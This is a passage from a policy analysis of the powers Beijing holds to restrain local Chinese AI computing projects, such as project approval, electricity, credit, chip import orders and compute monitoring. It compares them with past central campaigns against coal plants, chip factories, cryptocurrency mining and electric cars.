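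Detection in this game means that the central government both finds the subsidy and treats it as a breach. Better monitoring helps only with finding it. The 2025 survey asked for the number of chips at each site, so it could have revealed servers that a state firm had bought to avoid building a data centre. But if the rule covers only new data centres, the NDRC would have no grounds to punish the firm even if it knew about the purchase.

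A mayor may also be harder to deter than his city. If he counts only a third of the subsidy's cost because he expects to move on, he puts the gain at 4, while the city's gain is 2. A penalty of 4 that the city pays after he has gone will not stop him, even if detection is certain. A penalty that follows him to his next post could, but only if he weighs it at more than 4. The October 2026 provision threatens officials personally, but only over major losses. If a banned project leads to such a loss half the time, he would have to weigh the penalty at more than 8 to be deterred, even if investigators caught every case.

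## The powers Beijing holds over local AI projects

A ban on local AI projects would deter officials only if the centre could find out who was breaking it and make them stop. The centre's capacity to restrain local governments has four parts:

- It has to see what is happening, including which projects exist, who pays for them and what they do.
- It needs a legal or Party power to stop them.
- It has to enforce the order, so that officials and companies obey instead of working around it.
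- It has to sustain the order even when costs rise and people ask for exceptions.

Even if Beijing has all four powers, it might never use them to slow AI, because it wants AI to grow.

### Project approval

The NDRC and its local counterparts have the most control over publicly funded projects, since most private ones need only a filing. Planners can quickly hold up a computing centre that has not been built, but refusing permits does not stop machines that are already running.

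The NDRC applied this power to AI in its 2025 rules on small projects and centres without buyers. Much of the enforcement presumably falls to local planning commissions, which depend on the same leaders who want the projects.

### Electricity and energy quotas

Two centrally owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver electricity to most of the country. *Shanghai’s computing-grid coordination marks a national first* (Li, 2026) describes a trial in which State Grid's Shanghai subsidiary cut demand from data centres by 97.8 megawatts within two hours. Sixteen operators took part, including Alibaba and China Telecom. Li's newspaper calculated that this much power would run almost 140,000 Nvidia H100s, but the number is probably closer to 70,000, because the rest of the server and the cooling need power too.

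The trial does not show that State Grid cut computing by that much, because operators could switch to diesel generators or move jobs to other regions, so some of the work carried on. In an emergency the grid company could presumably disconnect a data centre altogether. But western Inner Mongolia, which includes the big data-centre cities of Hohhot and Ulanqab, gets its power from a company that the regional government owns.

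Energy quotas work more slowly. The centre sets energy and carbon targets for provinces, which divide them among cities and industries. A province given a tighter target could meet it by cutting energy use at its steelworks and not at its data centres. In June 2026, Securities Times reported that the NDRC and other ministries were starting a three-year energy-saving campaign in nine industries, which include steel, cement and coal power but not data centres.

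Local governments also use electricity to attract computing projects. Jiujiang subsidises power, is seeking lower tariffs and wants to join a pilot that connects users directly to renewable energy, according to 张 and 徐 (2026). Beijing would find it harder to use the grid to restrain a data centre with its own wind or solar supply.

### Bank credit and bond quotas

The central bank and the national financial regulator supervise the banks and can informally tell them to stop lending to a type of project. The Ministry of Finance controls local bond quotas. These powers matter most to indebted local governments and much less to companies as profitable as Alibaba and Tencent.

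Lenders can react quickly to a new restriction. In November 2026 the United States limited Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that bankers then paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that was to serve ByteDance. Chinese regulators could probably make banks just as nervous about a project in China.

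In December 2024, the State Council used its authority over bonds to make computing centres easier to finance. Reversing that change would stop some new projects. Cutting off all credit would be riskier, because a financing vehicle with a half-built centre might default on loans from state banks.

### State telecoms companies

The central government owns China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, so it can instruct them without going through a province or a city. MIIT addressed its 2025 plan for connecting the country's computing centres to the telecoms companies as well as to provincial departments. China News Service reported that the three companies had already begun building a test network with CAICT to link their own machines with scattered ones belonging to other owners.

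Beijing could probably pause these companies' own construction with one instruction to each, but they do not own the clusters of Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance. Beijing is also relying on them to add computing power, notably under its draft national data-centre plan.

### Registration of AI services

The CAC can refuse to register a public AI service, or have it taken offline, wherever in China the developer is based. If refused, the developer could also lose customers who pay with model vouchers.

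But a county can fill a data center with chips without the CAC's permission, and a developer that fails to register a model can keep improving it. The CAC's influence over big internet companies does extend well beyond registration, and in 2025 it told them not to buy certain chips.

### The 2025 orders against foreign chips

In mid-September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within American export limits, and several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The companies told their suppliers to stop all work on it, according to Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips*.

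The order was narrower than some early reports suggested. A correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) explains that the Financial Times first wrote that the order covered "all" Nvidia AI chips and later removed the word. The CAC did not publish the order, but the companies seem to have obeyed it, perhaps because they depend on the CAC's goodwill to run their apps and AI services.

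Beijing also ordered new data centre projects that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips, two people told Reuters, whose report appears in Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. In one north-western province, a private company with state funding put a planned data centre that would have used Nvidia chips on hold before breaking ground.

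The order could have affected a large part of the industry, since most Chinese data centres have received some state funding. Reuters put state funding for AI data centres at more than $100 billion since 2021. (This seems inconsistent with the 24.7 billion yuan Reuters found in procurement documents for 2024, so the two reviews probably counted different things.) But the sources did not name the regulator behind the order, or know whether it applied nationwide.

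Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the order as in force with no end date. But the entry dates from the day of the Reuters report, so it does not show whether the order still applied in late 2026.

### Exceptions in 2026

In January 2026 the United States began considering licences for Chinese customers to buy the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. Chinese customs authorities told their agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. They did not define "necessary", though university research labs might qualify, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases*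 (2026).

By July officials were reportedly telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200 chips for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and they wanted the companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. Several big internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the following months, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. ByteDance and Tencent were among the first to receive some, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

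Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting to enter the mainland. An H200 does about as many calculations a second as an H100, so if they were right, Beijing was keeping out about 600 exaflops of computing power, equal to 27% of China's total AI computing capacity in June.

That estimate may be too high. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter, before it stopped shipping them. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, each would have cost only $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. In mid-July a US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*,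 2026). The estimate could still be right if Nvidia recorded other sales elsewhere or intermediaries supplied some of the stockpile.

### Whether local projects complied

In 2026, Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures and found projects and equipment agreements worth more than 23 billion yuan that involved restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). The customers included ventures backed by local governments, universities and regional computing centres. One site in Gansu was due to receive thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but it is unclear whether they arrived.

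Local plans still included Nvidia chips a year after the Chinese order, but these documents do not prove that anyone broke it. The chips are "restricted" under American rules, and some projects may have received no state money, been nearly finished in late 2025 or obtained an exception.

The 23 billion yuan also includes buildings and power systems. Tencent alone had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). An instruction to a few big companies may therefore affect more computing power than an order that officials must enforce at many local sites.

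### Redirecting purchases without cutting AI

Chinese buyers moved away from Nvidia. The company shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to IDC figures in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

Beijing's orders were only one cause of the shift to Chinese chips. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) also cites American export restrictions. American policy played an even larger part in the latest shift. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips because of new American limits on overseas computing. Tencent was considering moving as much as half.

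The chip orders are the best evidence that the centre can quickly redirect a few large AI buyers. The CAC halted planned purchases of tens of thousands of chips, apparently within days. The centre also sustained a restriction that China's biggest technology companies disliked, keeping out large-scale H200 imports for most of 2026, with some exceptions.

They are much weaker evidence that the centre could cut total AI activity, which kept growing. Official figures, including those in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), imply that China added about 300 exaflops of AI computing capacity in each of the first two quarters of 2026, down from about 400 a quarter in the second half of 2025. The chip orders may have slowed growth, but American controls and the shortage of Chinese chips could also explain the slowdown.

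Companies also had sources of computing elsewhere. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese AI companies get 24% of their compute from Nvidia chips they rent abroad and 22% from smuggled chips (정 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*). Kok and colleagues cite a higher estimate of about 30% for overseas data centres.

Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia never pass through Chinese customs, so Beijing would need another way to control their use, such as ordering the companies to stop renting. Washington can restrict this computing through the supplier, because the new American rules require a licence before an overseas data centre can give a Chinese company access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s.

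An order to reduce AI overall would have to cover Chinese chips as well as rented and smuggled ones. It would also hurt the domestic chipmakers that benefited from the orders against Nvidia. But the centre has shown that it will accept some delay to AI development for another goal. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models in July 2026, so keeping its chips out probably slowed Chinese AI development. The centre seems to have accepted that delay to reduce its dependence on American suppliers.

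### What a national computing network would let the centre see

The central government's 2025 survey of computing facilities relied on companies to report their own machines. In January 2026, MIIT ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provinces and at key companies by the end of the year, according to CCTV News (央视新闻).

MIIT is also connecting scattered computing resources into a rental network. According to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, one national node already exists, and regional and industry nodes will connect to it. The national node gives each resource a unique identifier. MIIT's action plan aims to link the public computing resources of leading companies by 2026, two years before its target for the whole country.

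These connections could help Beijing monitor computing as well as rent it out. The construction plan for the nodes includes a safety system that collects real-time information from the machines, the platforms that offer them, the scheduling system and the applications. Officials might learn who is using a computing centre in Gansu as well as how busy it is, although the plan does not specify how much detail they would receive.

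How much officials see will also depend on which suppliers join. Shanghai's data bureau and telecoms regulator invited computing suppliers to apply by 15 June 2026 to join the city's platforms, and required them to promise to report the type and amount of computing they offered. The 2028 target covers only "public" computing, which seems to mean capacity available to outside customers. It may not cover the clusters that ByteDance or Alibaba keep for their own models, though MIIT's separate monitoring of key companies could include some of them.

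If 24% of Chinese AI companies' compute is abroad and the national database of computing resources covers 70% of the rest, officials could see about 53% of the total. This is a rough estimate because the 70% figure is not specific to AI chips.

Even complete data on how busy each machine is would not show what the machine is doing. A chip that is 90% busy could be training a new model or answering questions with an old one. To tell the difference, officials would need records of individual jobs and probably the developer's cooperation. Shanghai already asks firms for some of these records when they claim compute vouchers, but only because those firms want a subsidy.

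### Technical obstacles to the network

Customers still have trouble finding computing resources, moving jobs to them and using them well, according to CAICT's January 2026 study of the network. Industries and regions have built separate networks. The national supercomputing network has linked more than 30 centres, but their mix of chips is still an obstacle, according to 环球网.

Sharing computing jobs between centres seems to work well in some places. An executive whose company helps run the supercomputing network's core site in Zhengzhou told Guiyang Daily that sharing jobs had raised utilisation from below 50% to full capacity, though he has an interest in presenting the site as a success.

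Scheduling is difficult even when the connections are fast. Tang Daosheng, head of Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that matching different jobs to suitable machines was very complex. Fang Lei of DataCanvas told the newspaper that customers should decide how to combine computing from different suppliers, because they care most about the cost. If large customers combine computing through their own systems, the central platform will have less control over their jobs and may have less information about them.

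Reuters reported that in June 2025 Chen Yili, CAICT's deputy chief engineer, described a more centralised system in which "everything will be handed over to our cloud" for scheduling. Such a system could let officials delay or refuse computing jobs as well as observe them.

Monitoring computing centres takes much less technology than scheduling jobs across them. A centre can report how many chips it has and how busy they are even if those chips cannot run another city's jobs. The network could work poorly as a marketplace and still give Beijing much better information about local computing.

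### Audits and Party discipline

Audits and disciplinary investigations put pressure on the officials behind a project. The National Audit Office and local audit offices check how governments spend public money and review leaders' financial decisions. The Party's disciplinary commissions can investigate officials and end their careers. The central commission normally handles provincial leaders, while lower commissions handle most city and district officials.

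A mayor can still be investigated after he moves to his next post, but the investigation usually begins after the money is gone. This is true of both the central government's punishments for hidden debt and its October 2026 threat over major losses.

Audits and Party discipline are better suited to preventing waste than to slowing AI. Auditors could criticise a poor county's empty computing centre, but they would have little reason to object to a busy, profitable one that trained a frontier model. The Party would have to tell officials that fast AI development was now a fault before it could discipline them for it.

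### The powers compared

The quickest powers work best on large companies or centrally owned ones, while those that affect local officials most directly tend to be slower.

| Power and holder | Reach | Speed | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project approval: NDRC and local planners | New projects, especially publicly funded ones | Fast before construction; little effect afterwards | NDRC limits on small projects and centres without buyers, 2025 |
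| Electricity supply: mainly central grid companies | Data centres on their grids | Hours | Shanghai trial cut grid demand, but not necessarily computing |
| Energy quotas: centre and provinces | Provinces' total energy use | Months or years | Nine-industry campaign in 2026 left out data centres |
| Chip purchases and imports: CAC, customs and other central bodies | Large buyers and legal imports; less control over smuggling and overseas rental | Days for a few companies | RTX Pro 6000D cancellations; H200 import limits with exceptions |
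| Bank credit and bonds: financial regulators and Ministry of Finance | Indebted local governments more than rich companies | Fast for new loans; slower for existing projects | Bond rules made computing centres easier to finance from December 2024 |
| Registration: CAC | Public generative AI services, not training or data centres | Fast once a service is public | Developers must register public services |
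| Ownership of telecoms companies: central state | Their own data centres and networks | Probably fast for new construction | The centre uses them to build and connect computing |
| Audit and discipline: audit offices and Party commissions | Individual officials | Usually slow, after a loss | October 2026 threat over major losses |

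## Earlier attempts to restrain local investment

Beijing has used most of these powers before, against industries that local governments wanted to keep because they brought local officials revenue, growth or prestige. It tried to restrain coal power stations, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines, and makers of solar panels and electric cars, with very different results.

### Coal power

Until late 2014, a company that wanted to build a coal power station needed the NDRC's approval, which could take years. In November 2014 the central government gave this power to the provinces. Provincial officials had good reasons to approve projects, because construction raised GDP and new plants increased demand for local coal.

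The plants were also almost risk-free for their owners. Regulators set the price of electricity and divided running hours roughly equally among a province's coal plants. Suppose ten equal plants each run 5,000 hours a year, just enough to meet demand. If a company builds an eleventh, each plant gets about 4,545 hours. The new plant takes all its sales from the other ten, and the province gets no more electricity than before. But if a plant needs only 4,000 hours to cover its costs, the new one still makes a profit, and so would a twelfth.

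In *Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?*, Ren, Branstetter and colleagues (2019) collected records of 313 projects approved in the 17 months before the change and the 17 months after it. The average province approved about 120 megawatts a month under the old system. They estimated that it approved about 360 megawatts a month more after the change, allowing for differences in profits and running hours. Using a second method, better suited to data in which most months have no approvals, they estimated that the new rate was about three times the old one.

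Provinces that mined a lot of coal responded most. Each extra million tonnes of monthly coal output was associated with another 15 megawatts of approvals a month. The average province mined about 10 million tonnes a month, which implies 54,000 megawatts across 30 provinces over a year, or about a quarter of everything approved in 2015. Local coal output had made no significant difference when the central government decided on approvals.

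The change reached every province at once, so Ren and colleagues had no provinces under the old system to compare with. Part of the surge also came from provinces quickly approving a backlog of projects that had waited for years in Beijing, according to *Tsunami Warning*, a 2018 report by Shearer, Yu and Nace for the research network CoalSwarm. But a backlog would not easily explain why coal output began to matter only after the provinces took over. Shanxi, a big mining province, approved two projects that the environment ministry had vetoed, then another 21 in seven months.

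By March 2016 the provinces had approved more than 245 gigawatts of coal power, although the average plant was already running less than half the time. The NDRC and its energy agency then gave most provinces a "red light", which barred new permits and new construction, and later named individual plants that had to stop or slow down.

Shearer and colleagues used satellite images, permits and local reports to check what happened to the 512 gigawatts that these restrictions covered.

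| Status in July 2018 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Still under construction | 107 |
| Still moving towards construction | 44 |
| Frozen halfway through construction | 57 |
| No longer in the pipeline | 304 |

Most of the 304 gigawatts had presumably been dropped, though the total may include some finished plants. The red light had exceptions for poor areas, for plants that exported power to eastern cities and, most often, for plants that also heated homes. Plants totaling 85 gigawatts went ahead in red-light provinces. Officials also told the builders of another 57 gigawatts to slow down, but about half of that capacity showed little or no sign of doing so. At Shangluo in Shaanxi province, satellite images showed construction continuing right after an order to suspend it.

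Lavery, in *CoalSwarm research suggests 259 GW of coal-fired capacity being built in China*, noted that the CoalSwarm figures were controversial at the time. The total of 259 gigawatts included suspended plants, on the assumption that their owners would finish them. The University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability (2020) gave a more favourable account, reporting that the central government had cancelled or suspended about 159 gigawatts since 2015. That total counts suspended plants as successful restraint, even though CoalSwarm expected them to be completed.

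The restrictions worked better on projects that had not begun. In the first half of 2018, developers proposed only 2 gigawatts of new capacity. But after power shortages between 2020 and 2022, the centre made energy security a priority and let provinces approve and build more coal plants as insurance. Carbon Brief's *Why China is still building new coal* (2025) argues that China already had enough power stations, and that the bigger problem was a grid too inflexible to move electricity where it was needed. Two provinces or regions hit by shortages continued to export power.

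In 2022 and 2023 the provinces approved an average of about two coal plants a week. China added 78 gigawatts of coal power capacity in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10-year global high in 2025*, while its electricity generation from coal fell. Developers proposed or revived a record 161 gigawatts of coal power that year, according to Patel's *‘Rush’ for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* (2026).

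The centre has since tightened control again. *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026) reports that provinces approved only 8.6 gigawatts of coal power in the first half of 2026, 63% less than a year earlier, while 30 gigawatts of older projects started running. Qin and Shearer think closer scrutiny is starting to affect approvals. A central policy of 22 April called for "reasonable" control of coal capacity, but it came out too late to explain the whole six-month fall. While asking provinces to build fewer coal plants, the centre still protects the plants' income. Coal generators must sell most of their output under long-term contracts, and since January 2026 they have been entitled to at least 165 yuan a year for each kilowatt they keep available.

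### Chip factories

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, was supposed to make some of China's most advanced chips. The government of Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan, set it up in November 2017 with a company registered by Cao Shan. The district put in 200 million yuan for a 10% stake, and Cao promised 1.8 billion for the rest. He introduced himself to investors as a vice-president of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, according to KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips*.

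HSMC's plan called for 128 billion yuan (about $18.5 billion), and Hubei province listed the company among its key projects. According to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021), 112.3 billion yuan of that never arrived. In late 2019, a court suspended HSMC's right to use its land because of a dispute with a contractor, and construction stopped. In July 2020, the Wuhan government was still boasting that HSMC owned the only machine in mainland China able to make 7-nanometre chips, but an industry source told Caixin that SMIC had about ten.

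Other projects failed besides HSMC, including a $3 billion factory in Nanjing that went bankrupt and a GlobalFoundries project in Chengdu, according to eeNews Europe's *China plans to curb ‘chaos’ in domestic chip sector*. Jo's *China Halts Reckless Semiconductor Investments* reports that more than 50 large chip projects were under way in September 2020.

On 20 October 2020 the NDRC's spokeswoman, Meng Wei, criticised companies with "no experience, no technology, and no talent" and regions that launched projects blindly. She promised earlier detection of bad projects, closer work with banks, and a rule that, for large losses, "those who support something are those who are responsible". The quotations are from CSET's *Transcript of the National Development and Reform Commission October Press Conference*. Meng named no companies and did not say whether the NDRC would investigate past failures,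 according to SVMI's *China to curb 'chaos' in semiconductor industry and hold bosses accountable*.

A few weeks later the Dongxihu government took over all of HSMC, hoping to find new investors, but in February 2021 the company asked its whole workforce to resign. The project had stopped because it ran out of money, not because the NDRC intervened; construction had halted almost a year before Meng spoke.

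The chip industry as a whole kept growing. The national chip investment fund has raised 688 billion yuan over three rounds, the last in 2024, and local governments have continued to back regional companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's mature chips to make up 28% of world production, creating oversupply*. The spending continued despite the corruption investigations into the fund's executives described in South China Morning Post's *China’s state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal*. China imported a record amount of chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). An industry association quoted by Baptista (2026) puts China's share of world capacity for one common class of older chips at 37% in 2026 and expects it to reach 42% in 2028.

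Analysts disagree about whether this is too much capacity. One quoted by Tom's Hardware said several types of older chip were already in oversupply, while CSIS's *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China* argues that the market is too different from those for solar panels and electric cars to be compared with them. The 2020 warning was not meant to stop local governments from investing in chips, and it did not. In the same answer, Meng called the industry strategic and promised it more support. The October 2026 threat to punish officials for major losses in new industries, including AI, is very similar to her warning.

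### Cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that race to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new coins. Mining needs cheap electricity and an internet connection but no local customers, so it suited remote parts of China with more hydropower, coal or wind than they could sell. Local governments gained a buyer for surplus power, some investment and, in places, a high-tech company to show visitors.

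The campaign against cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for AI, because local governments also hosted warehouses of energy-intensive computers for mining. The centre disliked mining because it used a lot of energy, helped people move money outside the banking system, and did little for the rest of the economy.

Inner Mongolia was the first region to act against cryptocurrency mining. After the central government criticised it for missing its energy targets, regional officials decided in early 2021 to close the mines and keep more valuable users of power. On 21 May a State Council committee called for a nationwide crackdown on mining. In June Sichuan, a centre of hydropowered mining, told electricity companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days. In September the NDRC and ten other central bodies banned new mining projects and ordered local governments to phase out existing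 ones. They also forbade public funding for mines and raised the price mines paid for electricity by at least 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, enough to make most mining unprofitable.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at the University of Cambridge, estimated China's share of the computing power used for Bitcoin mining.

| Month | China's estimated share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | About 75% |
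| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

China's share was already falling before the ban. The zero is also misleading, because Cambridge located miners by the internet addresses they used to connect to mining groups, and miners can disguise those addresses. Nobody could have reinstalled a fifth of the world's mining capacity in China within a month, so many miners had probably stayed and hidden until they felt safer. The ban seems to have cut China's share by about half in a few months. Many of the other machines went abroad, notably to the United States and Kazakhstan.

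Mining later recovered. Hashrate Index, which tracks the industry, put China's share at about 14% in October 2025, the third largest in the world, though its method differs from Cambridge's, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The worldwide Bitcoin network was doing more than five times as many calculations a second in late 2025 as in April 2021, so China's 14% share represented more computing than its 46% share had in 2021, though newer machines use much less electricity for each calculation. Reuters attributed the revival to cheap power and a boom in data-centre building in energy-rich provinces such as Xinjiang. Some of the surplus capacity that local governments built for other purposes may therefore have helped miners to return.

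The best-known official punished over cryptocurrency mining was Xiao Yi, a former Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province (not the Fujian capital of the same name). Between 2017 and 2021 he gave a mining company subsidies and a secure electricity supply. At its peak the company ran more than 160,000 machines, and for several years it used about a tenth of the city's power. Xiao had officials falsify statistical reports and reclassify the company's electricity use so that the mine would not stand out.

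In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The abuse of power charge concerned his support for the mining company, but he had also taken about 125 million yuan in bribes over more than a decade, which on its own could have brought a life sentence. Other officials therefore could not tell how much of the punishment was for backing an industry that Beijing had turned against. Much of his support for the company also came before the national ban. The case might still make mayors hesitate to host a business that Beijing may later outlaw.

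### Solar panels and electric cars

The campaign against involution began with the July 2024 Politburo statement and became much more prominent in 2025. Premier Li Qiang attacked "involutionary competition" in his annual report that March. Thornton reports that *Seeking Truth*, the Party's main journal, ran nine commentaries on the subject in June and July, and in September published an article in which Xi promised to punish officials for illegal investment promotion and local protectionism.

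Local governments had backed both industries and hoped electric cars would help replace lost property income. The central government had picked solar panels, electric cars and batteries as the "new three" industries to drive growth.

The central government told carmakers to end price wars and, from June 2025, to pay small suppliers on time. Large carmakers had been paying these suppliers with IOUs lasting up to 270 days, which helped finance low prices. Regulators also acted against the sale of new cars as "used" ones, a practice used to hide discounts and collect subsidies. But Chen found that IOUs were still the main form of payment in early 2026, and that as competition grew, carmakers had ignored an earlier pledge against disruptive pricing.

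Industry-wide profit margins were 4.4% in 2025, compared with 4.3% in 2024 and 7.8% in 2017. Electric-car exports, meanwhile, doubled. About 400 electric-car makers have closed since 2018, leaving around 100, but most closed before the campaign, because of competition. In January 2026 the centre halved a tax exemption but renewed its subsidies for people buying electric cars, which were meant to increase sales in an industry it accused of selling too cheaply.

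Local support weakened in some places because the money ran out. State investors in the cities of Tongxiang, Ningbo and Nanning backed Neta, a carmaker that deliberately sold cars at a loss. When the investors stopped paying, Neta went bankrupt with debts of 26 billion yuan. Other carmakers, such as NIO in Anhui province, kept their local backers.

The campaign had a quicker effect on the price of polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels. The price rose by roughly half between early July and September 2025, as producers discussed a joint plan to buy up and close surplus factories. But in January 2026 the central market regulator warned those producers that agreeing on output or prices could break competition law. It was objecting to the most obvious way to achieve the lower production and higher prices that another part of the central government wanted. The centre had more direct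 control over exports. From April 2026 it stopped refunding value-added tax on solar panels sold abroad, and the provinces could not prevent this.

After the 1997 Asian financial crisis, Chinese industry associations tried to hold their members to agreed minimum prices, but nearly every attempt collapsed. Chen argues that Beijing can't expect much better results from its current campaign while it still judges local governments by growth. Manufacturers used only about 74% of their capacity in 2025, following a decline that began in 2021.

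### When central campaigns work

| Industry | Sites or firms | Local income at stake | Centre's attitude to the industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power | Hundreds of large plants | High, especially in mining provinces | Wanted less, then more after shortages | New proposals nearly stopped by 2018; boom from 2022 |
| Chip factories | Dozens of large projects | Moderate | Wanted more, but fewer failures | Growth continued |
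| Cryptocurrency mining | Many mines, some easily hidden | Low in most places | Wanted none | Share fell sharply within months; partial return |
| Solar panels and electric cars | Many firms with local backers | High | Wanted growth and higher prices | Mixed effect on prices; profits still low |

The central government was most effective at restraining cryptocurrency mining, the only one of the four industries that it did not want at all. Because the ban was complete, officials did not have to decide which mines were wasteful. In the other three industries they had to separate good projects from bad ones, and local governments could always argue that theirs were good. Local governments got around the coal restrictions mainly through exceptions for such projects.

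Agreement among central bodies also helped to restrain cryptocurrency mining. Eleven of them signed the September 2021 notice against it, and none had a reason to protect miners. In contrast, different regulators gave solar producers different messages, and the central government subsidised carmakers while its officials told them to stop cutting prices.

The number of companies also matters. Chen compares electric cars with food delivery, where Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan fought an expensive price war in 2025. Regulators could deal with the price war by talking to a few executives, but they can't do that with a hundred carmakers, many of which are backed by a city or province.

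Detection seems to matter less than one might expect. Nobody can hide a coal power station, and foreign researchers could see in satellite images that suspended ones were being finished. The central government failed to stop them because it allowed exceptions or did not enforce its orders. Cryptocurrency mines are easier to hide, but their electricity use reveals them unless someone falsifies the records, as officials did in Fuzhou.

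Local governments are likely to resist restraints on an industry that brings them a lot of revenue, but the property market shows that the centre can still impose them. In 2020 the centre limited how much developers could borrow, and Chen calls these limits the direct trigger of the crash. Local governments had been getting about 40% of their revenue from property, but they could do little to save it because the centre could restrict developers' credit without the cooperation of mayors. The centre has since tried to revive the market, so this restraint, like the one on coal, weakened when the economic cost became clear.

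These comparisons rest on a handful of cases, and several conditions changed together. Mining was the industry the centre most disliked, and it also brought most local governments little income. It is therefore impossible to tell from these cases alone how well the centre would restrain an industry that it had turned against but that local governments badly needed.

### How AI compares

In the number of organisations Beijing would have to control, AI looks more like two industries. Local governments have backed hundreds of small computing centres, which would be about as hard to control as carmakers or mines. But a few companies train most of the strongest models, on a small number of large clusters. These companies are more comparable to the food delivery companies, and Alibaba is in both of those groups.

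The income at stake also varies. Like a cryptocurrency mine, a half-empty computing centre employs few people and pays little tax, so a city might give it up with little resistance once the construction money is spent. A city that owns shares in a successful developer such as Zhipu has far more to lose.

The biggest difference from mining is that Beijing wants AI to grow. Its warnings so far resemble the ones it gave chipmakers in 2020. If it changed its mind, the experience with coal suggests that it could stop most new projects fairly quickly but would have more trouble with those already under way. It would also face pressure to relent whenever computing power was scarce, as it already is for China's large AI companies.

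Officials would find AI training harder to detect than cryptocurrency mining. A mining machine can do only one kind of calculation, so finding one running is enough to identify a mine. AI chips do many kinds of work. Inspectors could enforce a ban on all of it by checking electricity use and visiting sites, but to enforce a limit on training alone they would need records of individual computing jobs.

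Miners could also leave China more easily than AI companies can. They shipped their machines abroad and went on earning the same coins. An AI company has engineers, customers and data in China, and American rules restrict the computing power it can rent elsewhere. A Chinese ban on AI might therefore push less activity abroad than the mining ban did, and reduce the worldwide total by more.

Delay also matters more for AI clusters than for coal plants. A coal plant lasts for decades, so one that opens two years late still adds almost as much to the country's capacity in the long run. If a local government held up a finished AI cluster for two years, its chips would lose most of their useful life before it opened.

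## Whether Beijing could slow AI development

Beijing's campaigns against coal plants and cryptocurrency mines clearly aimed to reduce their number. "Slowing AI" is a vaguer goal, because a policy could stop dozens of county computing centres without delaying the next frontier model, or delay that model while leaving the centres alone.

### Four meanings of slowing AI

The phrase can mean at least four things:

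- Cutting wasteful building means stopping computing centres that would have few customers.
- Redirecting money means moving funds out of AI, or from one part of AI to another.
- Delaying use means keeping finished products from customers for longer, for instance by refusing to register a chatbot or license a driverless taxi.
- Limiting frontier training means preventing developers from making the strongest models as large or as capable as they otherwise would.

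Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, proposed a "speed limit" on frontier development for the United States and China in September 2026, according to Fortune's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Beijing's warnings to local governments, by contrast, have mostly been about waste. A country could cap training and still use more AI every year, because existing models would keep spreading.

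### The sceptical argument

The case for doubting that Beijing could slow AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Local officials gain from promoting AI.
2. Their support makes AI develop materially faster.
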